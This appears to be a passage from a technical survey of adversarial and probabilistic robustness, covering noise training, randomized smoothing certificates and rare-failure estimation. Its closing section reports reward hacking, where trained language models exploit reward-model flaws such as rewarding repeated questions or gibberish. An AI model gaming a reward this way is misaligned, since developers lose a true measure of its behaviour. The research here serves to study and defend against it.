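| Sutton and colleagues, weakest noise | 0.06 | length 5 | 87 | below 10⁻¹⁶⁰⁰ |
| Robey and colleagues | 0.018 | 8/255 in maximum norm | 77 | below 10⁻¹²⁰⁰ |

Noise training worked well in the first experiment, where the required error rate is easy to reach, and failed in the others. Robey and colleagues trained on uniform noise of up to 8/255 per color value and attacked the network within the same limit. Accuracy under attack was 1.08% after noise training and 1.25% after ordinary training.

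Sutton and colleagues measured average attack lengths, which are more informative than their success rates but harder to interpret. Among the noise-trained networks, attacks were longer when the training noise was stronger. They caution that this may be a selection effect, because a less accurate network misclassifies images near the boundary first, and the average excludes misclassified images. Attacks were shorter after training with the weakest noise than after ordinary training, which seems to conflict with the other experiments. One possible reason is that Sutton and colleagues' attack follows only the gradient at the original image. If noise training makes that gradient point more directly toward the nearest error, the attack can become shorter even if the boundary has moved away.

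### Objectives between the average and the maximum

In 2021, Rice, Bair and colleagues, in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, proposed a scale between the average loss that noise training minimizes and the maximum that adversarial training minimizes:

(E[loss^q])^(1/q).

At q = 1 the formula gives the average loss, and as q increases it approaches the maximum. Suppose the loss is 0.1 for nearly all perturbations and 10 for one in a million. The average is almost exactly 0.1, but the formula gives 2.5 at q = 10 and 8.7 at q = 100. Large values of q are difficult to use in training because the result can depend almost entirely on such rare perturbations, which ordinary sampling is very likely to miss. Robey and colleagues add that a given q has no clear meaning in terms of robustness.

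Their own method starts from the tolerance ρ and minimizes the average loss over the worst share ρ of perturbations, a quantity that finance calls conditional value at risk, or CVaR. It equals

min_α ( α + E[max(loss − α, 0)] / ρ ).

The algorithm draws random perturbations of each image and adjusts α until roughly a fraction ρ of the losses exceed it. It then changes the network's parameters to reduce those losses. With ρ = 1%, the value in the example is 0.101, so the one-in-a-million error barely affects training.

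Robey and colleagues prove that tolerating rare errors can greatly reduce the accuracy lost in exchange for robustness. They consider linear classifiers on two Gaussian classes, with perturbations drawn evenly from a ball of radius ε, and allow errors on a fraction ρ of the perturbations. The gap between the best possible clean error rate and the best probabilistically robust error rate shrinks like 1/√n in n dimensions for any fixed ρ above zero, but does not shrink at ρ = 0. This is again because a plane can cut off 1% of a high-dimensional ball and still pass very near the center. In 3,072 dimensions, allowing errors on 1% of perturbations lets the boundary come about 24 times as close to the image as allowing none.

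On CIFAR-10, the CVaR method of Robey and colleagues had 93.8% accuracy on clean images. With this method, 88.6% of test images met the requirement at ρ = 0.01, compared with 79.2% after ordinary training and 82.3% after PGD-based adversarial training. Its accuracy under attack was 0.7%, compared with 47.1% after adversarial training. On MNIST, its accuracy under attack was 26%, compared with 94% after adversarial training. Lowering ρ increased accuracy under attack and reduced clean accuracy. Robey and colleagues also tested the method of Rice and colleagues on CIFAR-10, where its accuracy was 85.1% on clean images and 3.2% under attack.

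### Probabilistic robustness as a by-product of adversarial training

*PRBench* (Yi Zhang and colleagues, November 2025) compared 13 training methods and found that adversarial training usually gave higher probabilistic robustness than methods designed to improve it. This follows partly from the definitions, since a network that withstands every perturbation within some limit also withstands all random perturbations within it, while the converse does not hold.

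The ranking also depends on which images one counts. *PRBench* measures probabilistic robustness only among images that the network classifies correctly before any noise. Robey and colleagues use the whole test set. Zhang and colleagues consider this inconsistent because, they argue, a network can't be meaningfully robust on an image it already gets wrong. The next table gives some of the *PRBench* results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with uniform noise of up to 0.03 per color value. Its last column multiplies the share of robust images by the clean accuracy to give a share of the whole test set.

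| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under C&W attack | Robust at ρ = 0.01, correctly classified images | Robust at ρ = 0.01, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0.0% | 89.8% | 85.2% |
| Uniform noise | 94.2% | 0.0% | 94.9% | 89.4% |
| CVaR | 89.9% | 0.0% | 92.6% | 83.2% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.8% | 49.2% | 98.0% | 82.2% |
| AT-PR | 86.4% | 47.4% | 98.2% | 84.8% |

AT-PR is a form of adversarial training that looks for errors surrounded by large regions of other errors. AT-PR and PGD-based training do best among correctly classified images, but noise training does best over all images because it hardly reduces clean accuracy. Measuring only correctly classified images is better for studying how errors are arranged around an image, while measuring all images is better for choosing a classifier that will face weak random noise, because it also counts the images the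 classifier gets wrong without noise.

Adversarial training comes out ahead on both measures when the noise is stronger. With uniform noise of up to 0.12, four times the earlier limit, the PGD-trained network remained correct on 94.9% of noisy copies, compared with 70.5% for the network trained on uniform noise. These figures correspond to about 79% and 66% over all test images. Training on Gaussian noise worked much better than training on uniform noise in this test, and matched adversarial training over all images. With Gaussian test noise of the same nominal strength, adversarial training led again, by about 77% to 66%.

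The CVaR results show how a weak attack can make a method look robust. After CVaR training, the network kept 33.5% accuracy under PGD with 20 steps, but none under Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner's C&W attack, which searches with a different loss. Robey and colleagues described CVaR training as needing considerably less computation than adversarial training, but in *PRBench* it took 61 seconds per pass through the training images, compared with 30 for PGD-based training, 160 for AT-PR and 3 for noise training.

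Adversarial training left a larger gap in robustness between training and test images than noise training did. Under a 20-step PGD attack, the PGD-trained network was 25 percentage points more accurate on training images than on test images. For robustness to noise of up to 0.03, its gap was 11 points, compared with 5 points for the network trained on uniform noise. Zhang and colleagues cautiously suggest that separate training methods for probabilistic robustness may not be needed in practice. Their suggestion is well supported when a classifier must withstand attacks or strong noise, but for weak noise alone, noise training takes less compute and leaves more images correctly classified.

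### A return to the average

In September 2026, Andi Zhang and colleagues presented Probabilistic Adversarial Training (PAT), which aims to improve probabilistic robustness directly. They derive a lower bound on it from the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Several terms in the bound cancel, and a simpler argument remains. When a network errs, it gives the correct class a probability of at most one half, so its loss is at least ln 2, or 0.69. The share of noisy copies with a loss that high cannot exceed the average loss divided by 0.69. Therefore

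μ ≤ E[loss] / 0.69.

Reducing the average loss under noise lowers this upper limit on the noise error rate μ, and noise training already does that.

For each image, PAT runs a gradient search with random noise added at every step, which favors perturbed copies that are close to the original and have a high loss. It then multiplies each copy's loss by a weight proportional to e^(−c·loss) to correct for favoring high losses. With the right c and many copies per image, the correction is exact, and Zhang and colleagues prove that the training step converges to the one for average loss under Gaussian noise. In practice, PAT uses one copy per image and a very small c, such as 0.001. Two copies whose losses differ by 10 then have weights that differ by only 1%, so PAT is close to adversarial training with a randomized attack.

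| Data and network | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD attack | Correct under noise of scale 0.1 | Correct under noise of scale 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 93.8% | 0.0% | 49.8% | 16.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Adversarial (PGD) | 82.0% | 45.8% | 95.3% | 77.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | PAT | 82.4% | 32.5% | 95.5% | 80.6% |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | Adversarial (PGD) | 49.6% | 24.0% | 92.1% | 59.0% |
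| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | Adversarial (MART) | 42.6% | 24.7% | 92.0% | 66.5% |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | PAT | 50.0% | 17.3% | 92.3% | 67.1% |

PAT had the highest accuracy under noise in every comparison, usually by a small margin, but it was less robust to attacks than PGD-based training. MART, a form of adversarial training that gives extra weight to misclassified images, nearly matched PAT under strong noise on CIFAR-100 and withstood more attacks, but had lower clean accuracy. The difference between the two kinds of robustness was clearest with training on one-step attacks. A ResNet-18 trained this way on CIFAR-10 was correct under 88.9% of random perturbations at scale 0.1, but its accuracy under PGD was 0.01%.

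Zhang and colleagues attribute much of PAT's advantage to its weights. Removing them lowered accuracy under the strongest noise from 67.1% to 64.0% for the Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100, but made almost no difference for a ResNet-18 on the same data. Since the weights are nearly equal, variation between training runs could account for some of the Wide ResNet's drop. The comparison leaves out noise training, although PAT's theory leads to the same objective. It is therefore unclear whether PAT's search, which takes more computation, is worthwhile for robustness to noise alone.

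## When accuracy under noise gives a worst-case guarantee

Noise training lowers a network's error rate under noise, but a thin region of misclassified inputs may still come very close to the image. Randomized smoothing avoids this problem by building a new classifier, which runs the network on many noisy copies of the image and returns the most common prediction. A region too thin to affect the error rate under noise doesn't affect the most common prediction either. If a large enough majority of the copies receive the same prediction, no perturbation up to a calculable length can change the new classifier's answer.

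*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives the standard version of this guarantee. Two earlier proofs gave smaller guarantees.

### A vote over noisy copies

Any classifier can serve as the base classifier f. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to assign to x + z, where x is the image and z is Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. Let p_A be the probability of the winning class and p_B that of the runner-up. Then g gives the same answer under every perturbation with a Euclidean length below

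R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

With two classes, p_B = 1 − p_A, and the formula becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). If σ = 0.5 and the network assigns the winning class to 99% of the noisy copies, R is 0.5 × 2.33 ≈ 1.16. The noise is far longer than R, with a length of about 28 for a CIFAR-10 image and 194 for a 224 by 224 image.

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. They certify an image in four steps:

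1. Run f on 100 noisy copies and take the most common class as the likely winner.
2. Run f on 100,000 fresh copies and count how many get that class.
3. Compute from the count a lower limit on p_A that holds with 99.9% confidence, and assign all the remaining probability to the runner-up.
4. If the limit is above one half, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(limit). Otherwise, abstain.

The second step needs fresh copies because reusing the first sample would give too high an estimate for a class that won the first count partly by luck. The simplified formula in the third step gives a smaller radius than the full formula when the other votes are split among several classes. With σ = 0.5, a winner at 60% and a runner-up at 10%, the full formula gives a radius of 0.38 and the simplified one gives 0.13.

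Predicting a label without certifying it takes far fewer copies. In Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet experiments with σ = 0.25, a vote over 100 copies took 0.15 seconds per photograph and labeled 65% of the photographs correctly. The procedure abstained on 12%, where the votes for the top two classes were too close to determine a winner. An attacker can exploit this rule with a perturbation slightly shorter than the certified radius, which cannot change the true winner but can make the vote so close that the procedure abstains.

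### Why the half-space is now the worst case

The proof is simplest for two classes. An attacker who adds δ to the image moves the center of the noise from x to x + δ. We know only that f assigns class A to a share p_A of the noise around x, and from this we find the smallest share that class A could have around x + δ.

The density of the moved noise at a point, divided by that of the original noise, depends only on how far the point lies in the direction of δ, and this ratio increases in that direction. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result about statistical tests, moving the noise raises the error rate most when the errors lie where the ratio is highest. That region is everything beyond some plane perpendicular to δ. The worst possible base classifier is therefore linear, and its error set is a half-space.

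By the flat-boundary formula, the plane lies σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x. The move brings the center closer to it by ‖δ‖, so the share of class A falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ).

This share stays above one half, and class A keeps winning, as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

Ford and colleagues expanded the error set in every direction. Among error sets that start with the same probability, a half-space gains the least from this expansion. Here the noise shifts in a single direction instead, which makes a half-space gain the most. Both operations change a half-space's probability by the same amount, so the two theorems contain the same expression.

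Cohen and colleagues also proved that no radius larger than R can be guaranteed without more information about f. For any perturbation longer than R, there is a base classifier with the same p_A and p_B whose smoothed prediction changes. If f is linear, smoothing does not change its predictions, and R is exactly the distance to its decision boundary.

### The guarantee covers only the vote

The base network may still have an error very close to the image, such as the thin spike described earlier, which starts 0.01 away. A perturbation of about that length makes the network err but does not change the vote, because almost no noisy copies land in the spike, wherever the noise is centered. The guarantee therefore does not cover a single run of the network without the vote.

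Smoothing can also make a classifier less robust. The shell of errors described earlier begins at a distance of 5.71 from a CIFAR-10 image, so no shorter perturbation fools the unsmoothed network. At σ = 0.1, the network misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies, so the vote's certified radius is only 0.23. The vote actually changes at a distance of about 1.4, because moving the center that far puts half of the noisy copies in the shell.

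### What a finite number of votes can prove

If f assigned class A to every possible input, the true radius would be infinite, but no sample could prove it. After N unanimous votes, the lower limit on p_A at 99.9% confidence is 0.001^(1/N), or about 1 − 6.9/N. The radius therefore has a ceiling:

| Unanimous votes | Lower limit on p_A | Largest certified radius | Radius at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
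| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.5σ | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.2σ | 1.6 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.8σ | 1.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.3σ | 2.2 |

Ten times as many votes add only about half a σ to the radius, and collecting votes is slow. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds on one graphics card to certify one ImageNet photograph. *RRISE* (2026) puts the computing time for all 50,000 photographs in the usual ImageNet test set at more than 1,500 GPU-hours.

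Methods that need less computation usually give a weaker guarantee. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) replaced the certificate with a test that needs one run of the network. They calibrated it so that, on average, at most 5% of future images pass the test after a perturbation has changed their label. At a radius of 0.14 on ImageNet, 56% of photographs passed this test, while ordinary smoothing with 2,000 copies certified 70%. The 5% limit holds for images drawn at random, not for any particular image or class, so it does not apply when an attacker can choose which image to alter.

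### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but it gives useful radii only if that classifier is accurate under noise. At σ = 0.5, a radius of 0.5 requires 84% of the votes and a radius of 1 requires 98%. Networks trained only on clean images fall far short of these shares. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that the vote labels correctly and certifies at that radius or beyond. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) found that certified accuracy dropped sharply on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet without noise training.

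Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their base networks on noise of the same σ. Noise training did little against most of the attacks described in the previous section, but combined with a vote it gives a provable guarantee. Stronger noise allows larger radii but hides more of the picture. Their ResNet-50 classified 67% of unaltered photographs correctly at σ = 0.25, 57% at 0.5 and 44% at 1.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, avoided training a classifier on noisy images by removing the noise before classification. They used a diffusion model, an image generator trained to turn noisy images into clean ones, and passed its output to an ordinary classifier. The theorem still applies because the two models together count as one base classifier. Removing the noise in a single pass worked better than the usual gradual process, probably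 because each extra step adds noise and can destroy information about the original image.

The table compares certified accuracy on ImageNet. Its second column shows how much all color values can change at once within the radius, in 8-bit levels.

| Euclidean radius | Change in every color value | Cohen and colleagues | Best earlier method | Carlini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 49% | 57.0% | 71.1% |
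| 1.0 | 0.66 | 37% | 44.6% | 54.3% |
| 2.0 | 1.3 | 19% | 30.4% | 29.5% |
| 3.0 | 2.0 | 12% | 23.4% | 13.1% |

Carlini and colleagues relied on models trained with extra data, which the earlier methods did not use. Their weak result at radius 3 may be partly due to the number of noisy copies they drew, which was 10,000 per photograph, with σ no larger than 1. With these settings, a photograph can be certified at radius 3 with 99.9% confidence only if at most 3 of the 10,000 copies get a different label.

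Later methods improved on these figures. *DensePure* (2022) repeats the denoising several times for each noisy copy and takes a majority vote. This raises certified accuracy but can take 52 minutes for one photograph. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (Jang, 2024) fine-tunes the classifier on denoised images, leaving out those in which the denoiser seems to have invented content. This gave the highest certified accuracy among denoising methods at the time, at every radius tested.

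Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) achieved the strongest overall ImageNet results in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*. They trained a single network to represent noisy and clean versions of an image in the same way, so it needs no separate denoiser. It had higher certified accuracy than the method of Carlini and colleagues at every radius, by 5.3% on average and up to 11.6% at larger radii, and used about 1/85 of the computation. The best certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 is therefore above 71%.

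Strong noise lowers accuracy even with good denoisers. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) tested several denoising methods at σ = 2. With the best method, the classifier labelled 48% of unaltered photographs correctly, compared with 88.6% without noise.

Verification methods that analyze the network directly, without sampling, give guarantees that hold with certainty, but they have had less success on large images. Zargarbashi and colleagues cite a certified accuracy of 35.0% for one such method on ImageNet at a radius of 0.14, compared with 56.1% for smoothing, though the two figures come from different network designs.

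### The guarantee for each pixel

When an attacker may change every pixel, a given R guarantees less as the input dimension n grows, even though n does not appear in the formula for R. By the conversion between norms given earlier, a radius of R guarantees only R/√n in the maximum norm. For a 224 by 224 image, a radius of 1 covers changes of up to 1/388 per color value, or 0.66/255. Covering the common limit of 8/255 would take a radius of 12.2. Even with 100,000 unanimous votes, this would require σ to be at least 3.2, more than three times the range from black to white.

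Three papers from 2020 showed that other kinds of noise do not remove this factor of √n. In *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) considered noise that is independent and identically distributed across coordinates. Their worst-case base classifier adds up the pixel values. As in Goodfellow and colleagues' calculation, random changes to the pixels mostly cancel in this sum, while equal shifts accumulate. A shift of about σ/√n in every pixel can therefore overturn the vote.

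*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) dropped the assumption of independence. Noise that protects every base classifier must have nearly the same distribution before and after any permitted shift, since otherwise some base classifier could distinguish the two and change its vote. The paper used this to prove that the standard deviation of the noise must grow like √n in at least 99% of the coordinates for a fixed maximum-norm limit. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) extended this limitation to noise whose distribution varies from one image to the next. Dividing the Gaussian radius by √n therefore gives close to the best maximum-norm guarantee that the method can provide.

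Blum and colleagues infer that in large images the noise must eventually obscure the content. Whether it does depends on how much the extra pixels repeat one another. If a 224 by 224 image is a 56 by 56 image with each pixel copied into a 4 by 4 block, like the enlarged digits described earlier, the classifier can average each block and tolerate four times the σ. The certified radius and √n are then both four times as large, so the guarantee per pixel stays the same. Real photographs gain some new detail at higher resolution, but Cohen and colleagues point out that they still tolerate more noise.

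These theorems limit the robustness one can prove from vote shares, but a classifier may be more robust than that. Suppose a classifier checks only whether one particular color value is above 0.5, and that value is 1 in a given image. No change smaller than 0.5 in either norm can alter the answer. Smoothing correctly gives a Euclidean radius of 0.5, but for a 224 by 224 image it guarantees only 0.5/388 in the maximum norm. A linear classifier with equal weights on all the color values could have the same vote share and would fail at 0.5/388, so one cannot tell the two classifiers apart from the vote share alone.

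Yang and colleagues suggest two ways around the limit. One is to collect more information about the base classifier than its vote share. An earlier algorithm did this, using about 100 times as much computation. The other is to make better use of the votes when there are more than two classes. Current methods consider only the top two classes, and the limit still applies to these methods.

### Changes that invalidate the formula

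The proof compares two Gaussian distributions that differ only in their centers, so apparently harmless changes to the vote can invalidate it. Some systems discard noisy copies that the network classifies with low confidence before the vote. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) showed in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* that the usual formula can then certify too large a radius.

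In one of their examples, the input is a single number and σ = 1. The filter keeps noisy copies below −1, which get label 0, and copies above 1, which get label 1. For an input of −0.1, label 0 receives 57.6% of the retained votes, and the formula gives a radius of 0.19. But by symmetry, the winning label changes at zero, only 0.1 away. The formula fails because moving the input also changes how many copies the filter keeps.

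Dividing by the total number of copies, including the discarded ones, fixes this. The two labels then have shares of 18.4% and 13.6%, and the formula with p_A and p_B gives exactly 0.1. Khilji and colleagues prove that the usual calculation remains valid if the retained inputs form a convex set. But in general, vote shares among the retained copies do not guarantee any radius. In a published system with a confidence filter, the researchers found inputs whose label changed within the radius that the usual calculation gave.

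*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) proves that the guarantee still holds when the noise level σ differs between images, as long as σ is constant throughout the region being certified. In *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025) let σ differ between pixels. The guaranteed region is then an ellipsoid that extends further in directions with more noise, but the radius that holds in every direction depends on the pixel with the least noise.

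### Certificates for wrong answers

A certificate guarantees that the vote's answer stays the same, not that it is correct. In the ImageNet test by Zargarbashi and colleagues, smoothing certified 70.1% of photographs at a radius of 0.14, but only 56.1% were both certified and correctly classified. One in five certified answers was therefore wrong, even though nobody had attacked the images.

In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue that certificates do not by themselves make a system secure. An attacker who moves an image beyond its certified radius may push it far enough into the region of a wrong class that the procedure certifies the wrong label. A certificate therefore does not show that an image is unaltered. Attackers can also use certificates to rule out distances that are too short to search. Even a small rotation of the image may fall outside the certified radius.

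The guarantee helps when something else limits how far the attacker can move the image. If a received image has a certified radius of 1 and the attacker moved it by less than 1, the vote on the original image would have given the same label. Cullen and colleagues accept this reasoning, but a deployed system usually cannot check the size of the change, because it never receives the original image.

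## Inferring searched-for failures from average behavior

A certificate from randomized smoothing covers only the vote over a network's predictions on noisy copies of an input. For an ordinary network, testers usually have only a record of random trials, often with no failures. They can use this record to bound how often the network fails on inputs drawn the same way, but they can infer almost nothing from it about what failures a search could find.

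### What a test without failures shows

If a network passes N independent trials without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate μ is at most about 3/N, because the probability of N successes is (1 − μ)^N, which is 5% when μ is about 3/N. This bound holds for any network, as long as later inputs come from the same distribution as the trials.

Even then the limit may be too weak to be useful. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that developers test language models on hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day. A model that passes a thousand trials without failing could still fail three million times in a billion queries.

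A record with no failures is even weaker evidence about the adversarial distance. The table uses the flat-boundary formula for Gaussian noise to convert the limit on μ into a distance.

| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on μ | Least distance to a flat boundary | Share of typical noise length, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 2.3σ | 4% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 3.1σ | 6% |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 4.8σ | 9% |
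| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 6.0σ | 11% |
| 3 trillion | 1 in a trillion | 7.0σ | 13% |

Typical noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a length of 55σ. After 3 billion trials without an error, raising the inferred distance to the boundary by one σ takes almost 800 times as many trials. The distances in the table guarantee nothing if the boundary isn't flat, because a narrow region of misclassified inputs could still reach almost to the image.

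### Splitting one rare event into many common ones

Estimating a failure rate μ to within about 10% by counting failures takes roughly 100/μ trials, or 100 billion if the rate is one in a billion. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) reduces the number of trials by using multilevel splitting, a technique that dates from 1951. The technique requires a score for how close the network is to failing. For a classifier, the score is the highest output for any wrong class minus the output for the correct class. It is negative while the answer is right and reaches zero when the answer changes.

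Their main settings give the following procedure:

1. Draw 10,000 random perturbations of the input and compute the score of each.
2. Set a level that only the highest-scoring tenth reach, and discard the rest.
3. Duplicate the survivors at random until there are 10,000 again.
4. Move each copy by 1,000 small random steps, rejecting any step that would take it below the level. This spreads the copies out over the region above the level.
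5. Repeat with higher and higher levels until the level reaches zero, and multiply together the shares that passed.

If a tenth of the copies pass each of nine levels, the estimate is 0.1⁹, or one in a billion. Computing this estimate takes around 90 million runs of the network instead of 100 billion. Whenever the estimate is positive, the last set of copies also contains actual failures.

Webb and colleagues tested the method on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already shown that 172 of 500 properties of this network could be violated and the rest could not. Splitting found a violation of all 172. Ordinary random sampling with ten billion samples missed 8 of them and took about three minutes per property, compared with three seconds for splitting. On larger image classifiers, including one with about 2 million parameters, the estimates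 from splitting agreed with direct counting wherever failures were common enough to count.

When the true rate is zero, the levels would keep approaching zero indefinitely. Webb and colleagues therefore stop once the running product falls below a chosen floor, and report a rate of zero. In one experiment the floor was about 10⁻¹⁰⁹. Even when the failure rate is this small, the nearest failure can be close to the image. Under Gaussian noise, a flat boundary with a failure rate of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ is 21σ from the image, which is less than half the length of a typical noise vector on CIFAR-10.

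Splitting can also underestimate the failure rate. It follows the score upwards in small steps, so it works well if inputs close to failure have neighbors that are closer still. If a small region of errors is surrounded by confident correct answers, the score doesn't rise gradually toward it, and the copies may miss it. Agreement with direct counting can't rule this out for the rarest failures, because direct counting finds none of them.

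A graded estimate can still show things that a yes-or-no method misses. Webb and colleagues tracked an MNIST network during training designed to make it provably robust to changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. Its robustness to random changes of up to 0.3 began to fall after about 20 passes through the data. The method that computes the proofs ran out of memory for changes that large.

### Rare outputs of language models

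Text is made of discrete tokens (words or pieces of words), so there are no small steps between inputs. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied the simplest version of the problem, which is how often a small language model would output one particular token next when given a random string of roughly 20 to 35 tokens. They used models with one, two and four layers, eight kinds of random text, and target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion strings to get reference values, but limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs.

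Two of their methods use importance sampling. They draw inputs from a different distribution q, in which the rare output is more common, and correct for the change by weighting each input by its original probability p divided by q:

P(failure) = E_q[ p(x)/q(x) · 1(x fails) ].

Importance sampling can greatly reduce the number of samples needed. If a flat boundary lies 6σ from an image, the failure rate is one in a billion. When the noise is centered on the nearest error instead of the image, half of the samples fail, and about 700 weighted samples give the rate to within 10%. But this requires already knowing where the nearest error is. Wu and Hilton make the same point about text, where importance sampling is at least as hard as searching for an input that triggers the output. One of their two importance sampling methods reuses the gradient search from a known attack on language models.

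Wu and Hilton's other approach estimates the probability of failure without searching for failing inputs. For each of the 65,536 random strings, it records the list of 512 numbers inside the model just before the output. It splits each list into a part along one chosen direction and a remainder, then combines every part with every remainder. This gives about 4.3 billion artificial lists, and the estimate is the share of them that would produce the target token. Combining them this way is valid only if the two parts are independent. In their tests, importance sampling was more accurate than this method, and both were better than ordinary sampling.

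In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found that the ranking of the methods depends on how errors are scored. Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates because their error measure is infinite when an estimate is zero, but the adjustment used the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Without it, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens because it had found no input that produced them. The pairing method tended to overestimate, most of all for the rarest tokens.

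Parulekar and Liu added their own method, which applies multilevel splitting to the numbers inside the model. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, their method had the lowest error on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with the pairing method on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, the pairing method did best because it tends to overestimate, which is the safer error.

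None of these estimates is precise. For a fixed method, the standard deviation of the error across target tokens was 0.6 to 3.1 orders of magnitude, so an estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of four and sometimes by a factor of a thousand. The reference values are uncertain too. At a true rate of 10⁻⁹, 4.3 billion samples contain only about four hits, for a standard error of 48%. Parulekar and Liu describe their method as a way to estimate risk, not as certification. It samples from a distribution fitted to the model's internal numbers, and some of the samples may not correspond to any possible text.

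Researchers have also begun to estimate rare failures in more realistic settings. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies importance sampling to whole answers. It samples answers from a version of the model altered to be more harmful, then weights them to estimate the original model's failure rate.

Jones and colleagues instead extrapolate from the queries most likely to get harmful answers. For each test query, they measure p, the probability that the model gives a harmful answer, and convert it to a score ψ = −ln(−ln p). They assume that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above a given value falls linearly as that value rises. They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it to larger numbers of queries. They use at most 1,000 queries to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were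 within a factor of ten in 72% of cases, and 34% were too low. All the queries came from one distribution, and Jones and colleagues note that real attackers may adapt their queries to the model.

### Equally rare failures can be easy or hard to find

An attacker's chance of success would be unknown even if one of these methods gave the exact failure rate, because the rate doesn't determine how hard the failures are to find.

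Wu and Hilton give the example of a network that computes a cryptographic hash, whose output looks random, and fails when the first 100 bits match a fixed pattern. Its failure rate is about 10⁻³⁰, which is easy to calculate by treating the output as random. Finding a failing input would take about 10³⁰ attempts, because no known search does better than guessing. A linear classifier whose boundary lies 11.5σ from an image also fails on about 10⁻³⁰ of noisy copies of that image, but a single gradient step finds an error.

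Trained image classifiers are vulnerable to gradient attacks, which shows that they behave much more like the linear classifier. A very low failure rate is therefore poor evidence that their errors are hard to find.

### Reward models under optimization

Training can select unusual inputs even without an attacker. A reward model is a network that scores another model's outputs, usually after training on human judgments. Developers then train the other model to produce high-scoring outputs. If the reward model overrates some kinds of output, the other model tends to learn to produce them.

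Which answers a reward model misjudges matters more than how large its errors are. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a model that rates every answer too high by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so picking the highest-rated answer does no harm. The harm comes from answers that the model rates too high compared with their alternatives.

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, searched for such answers using three reward models that were among the best on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models prefer the better of two answers. They trained a language model to write answers that the target reward model scored above average and another reward model scored very low. An attack succeeded if the target preferred the generated answer to an ordinary one and human judges disagreed. The judges evaluated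 50 pairs for each method.

| Reward model | Success of searched-for answers | Success after ordinary over-training |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 18% |

For the last column, Bukharin and colleagues trained a language model on the reward model's scores, continuing for three times as long as was useful. Its answers were often still good, with quirks such as too much formatting. The deliberate search found much cruder failures. One reward model gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the question, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation.

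Bukharin and colleagues then trained new reward models with about 1,000 of these bad answers included as examples of what to reject. After two rounds, their attack no longer worked. Language models trained on the new scores kept improving for two to three times as many steps before their answers got worse. Yet average accuracy on RewardBench rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%, so a developer comparing the old and new reward models by that measure would have seen them as almost equal.

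Ordinary training can also go wrong without a deliberate attack. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton in which a fixed reward model stood in for human judges. As training moved the language model further from its starting point, its true score rose and then fell. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the same pattern when the reward comes from a checklist of criteria. On medical questions, the true score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and then declined, while the score being optimized kept rising, to 72%.

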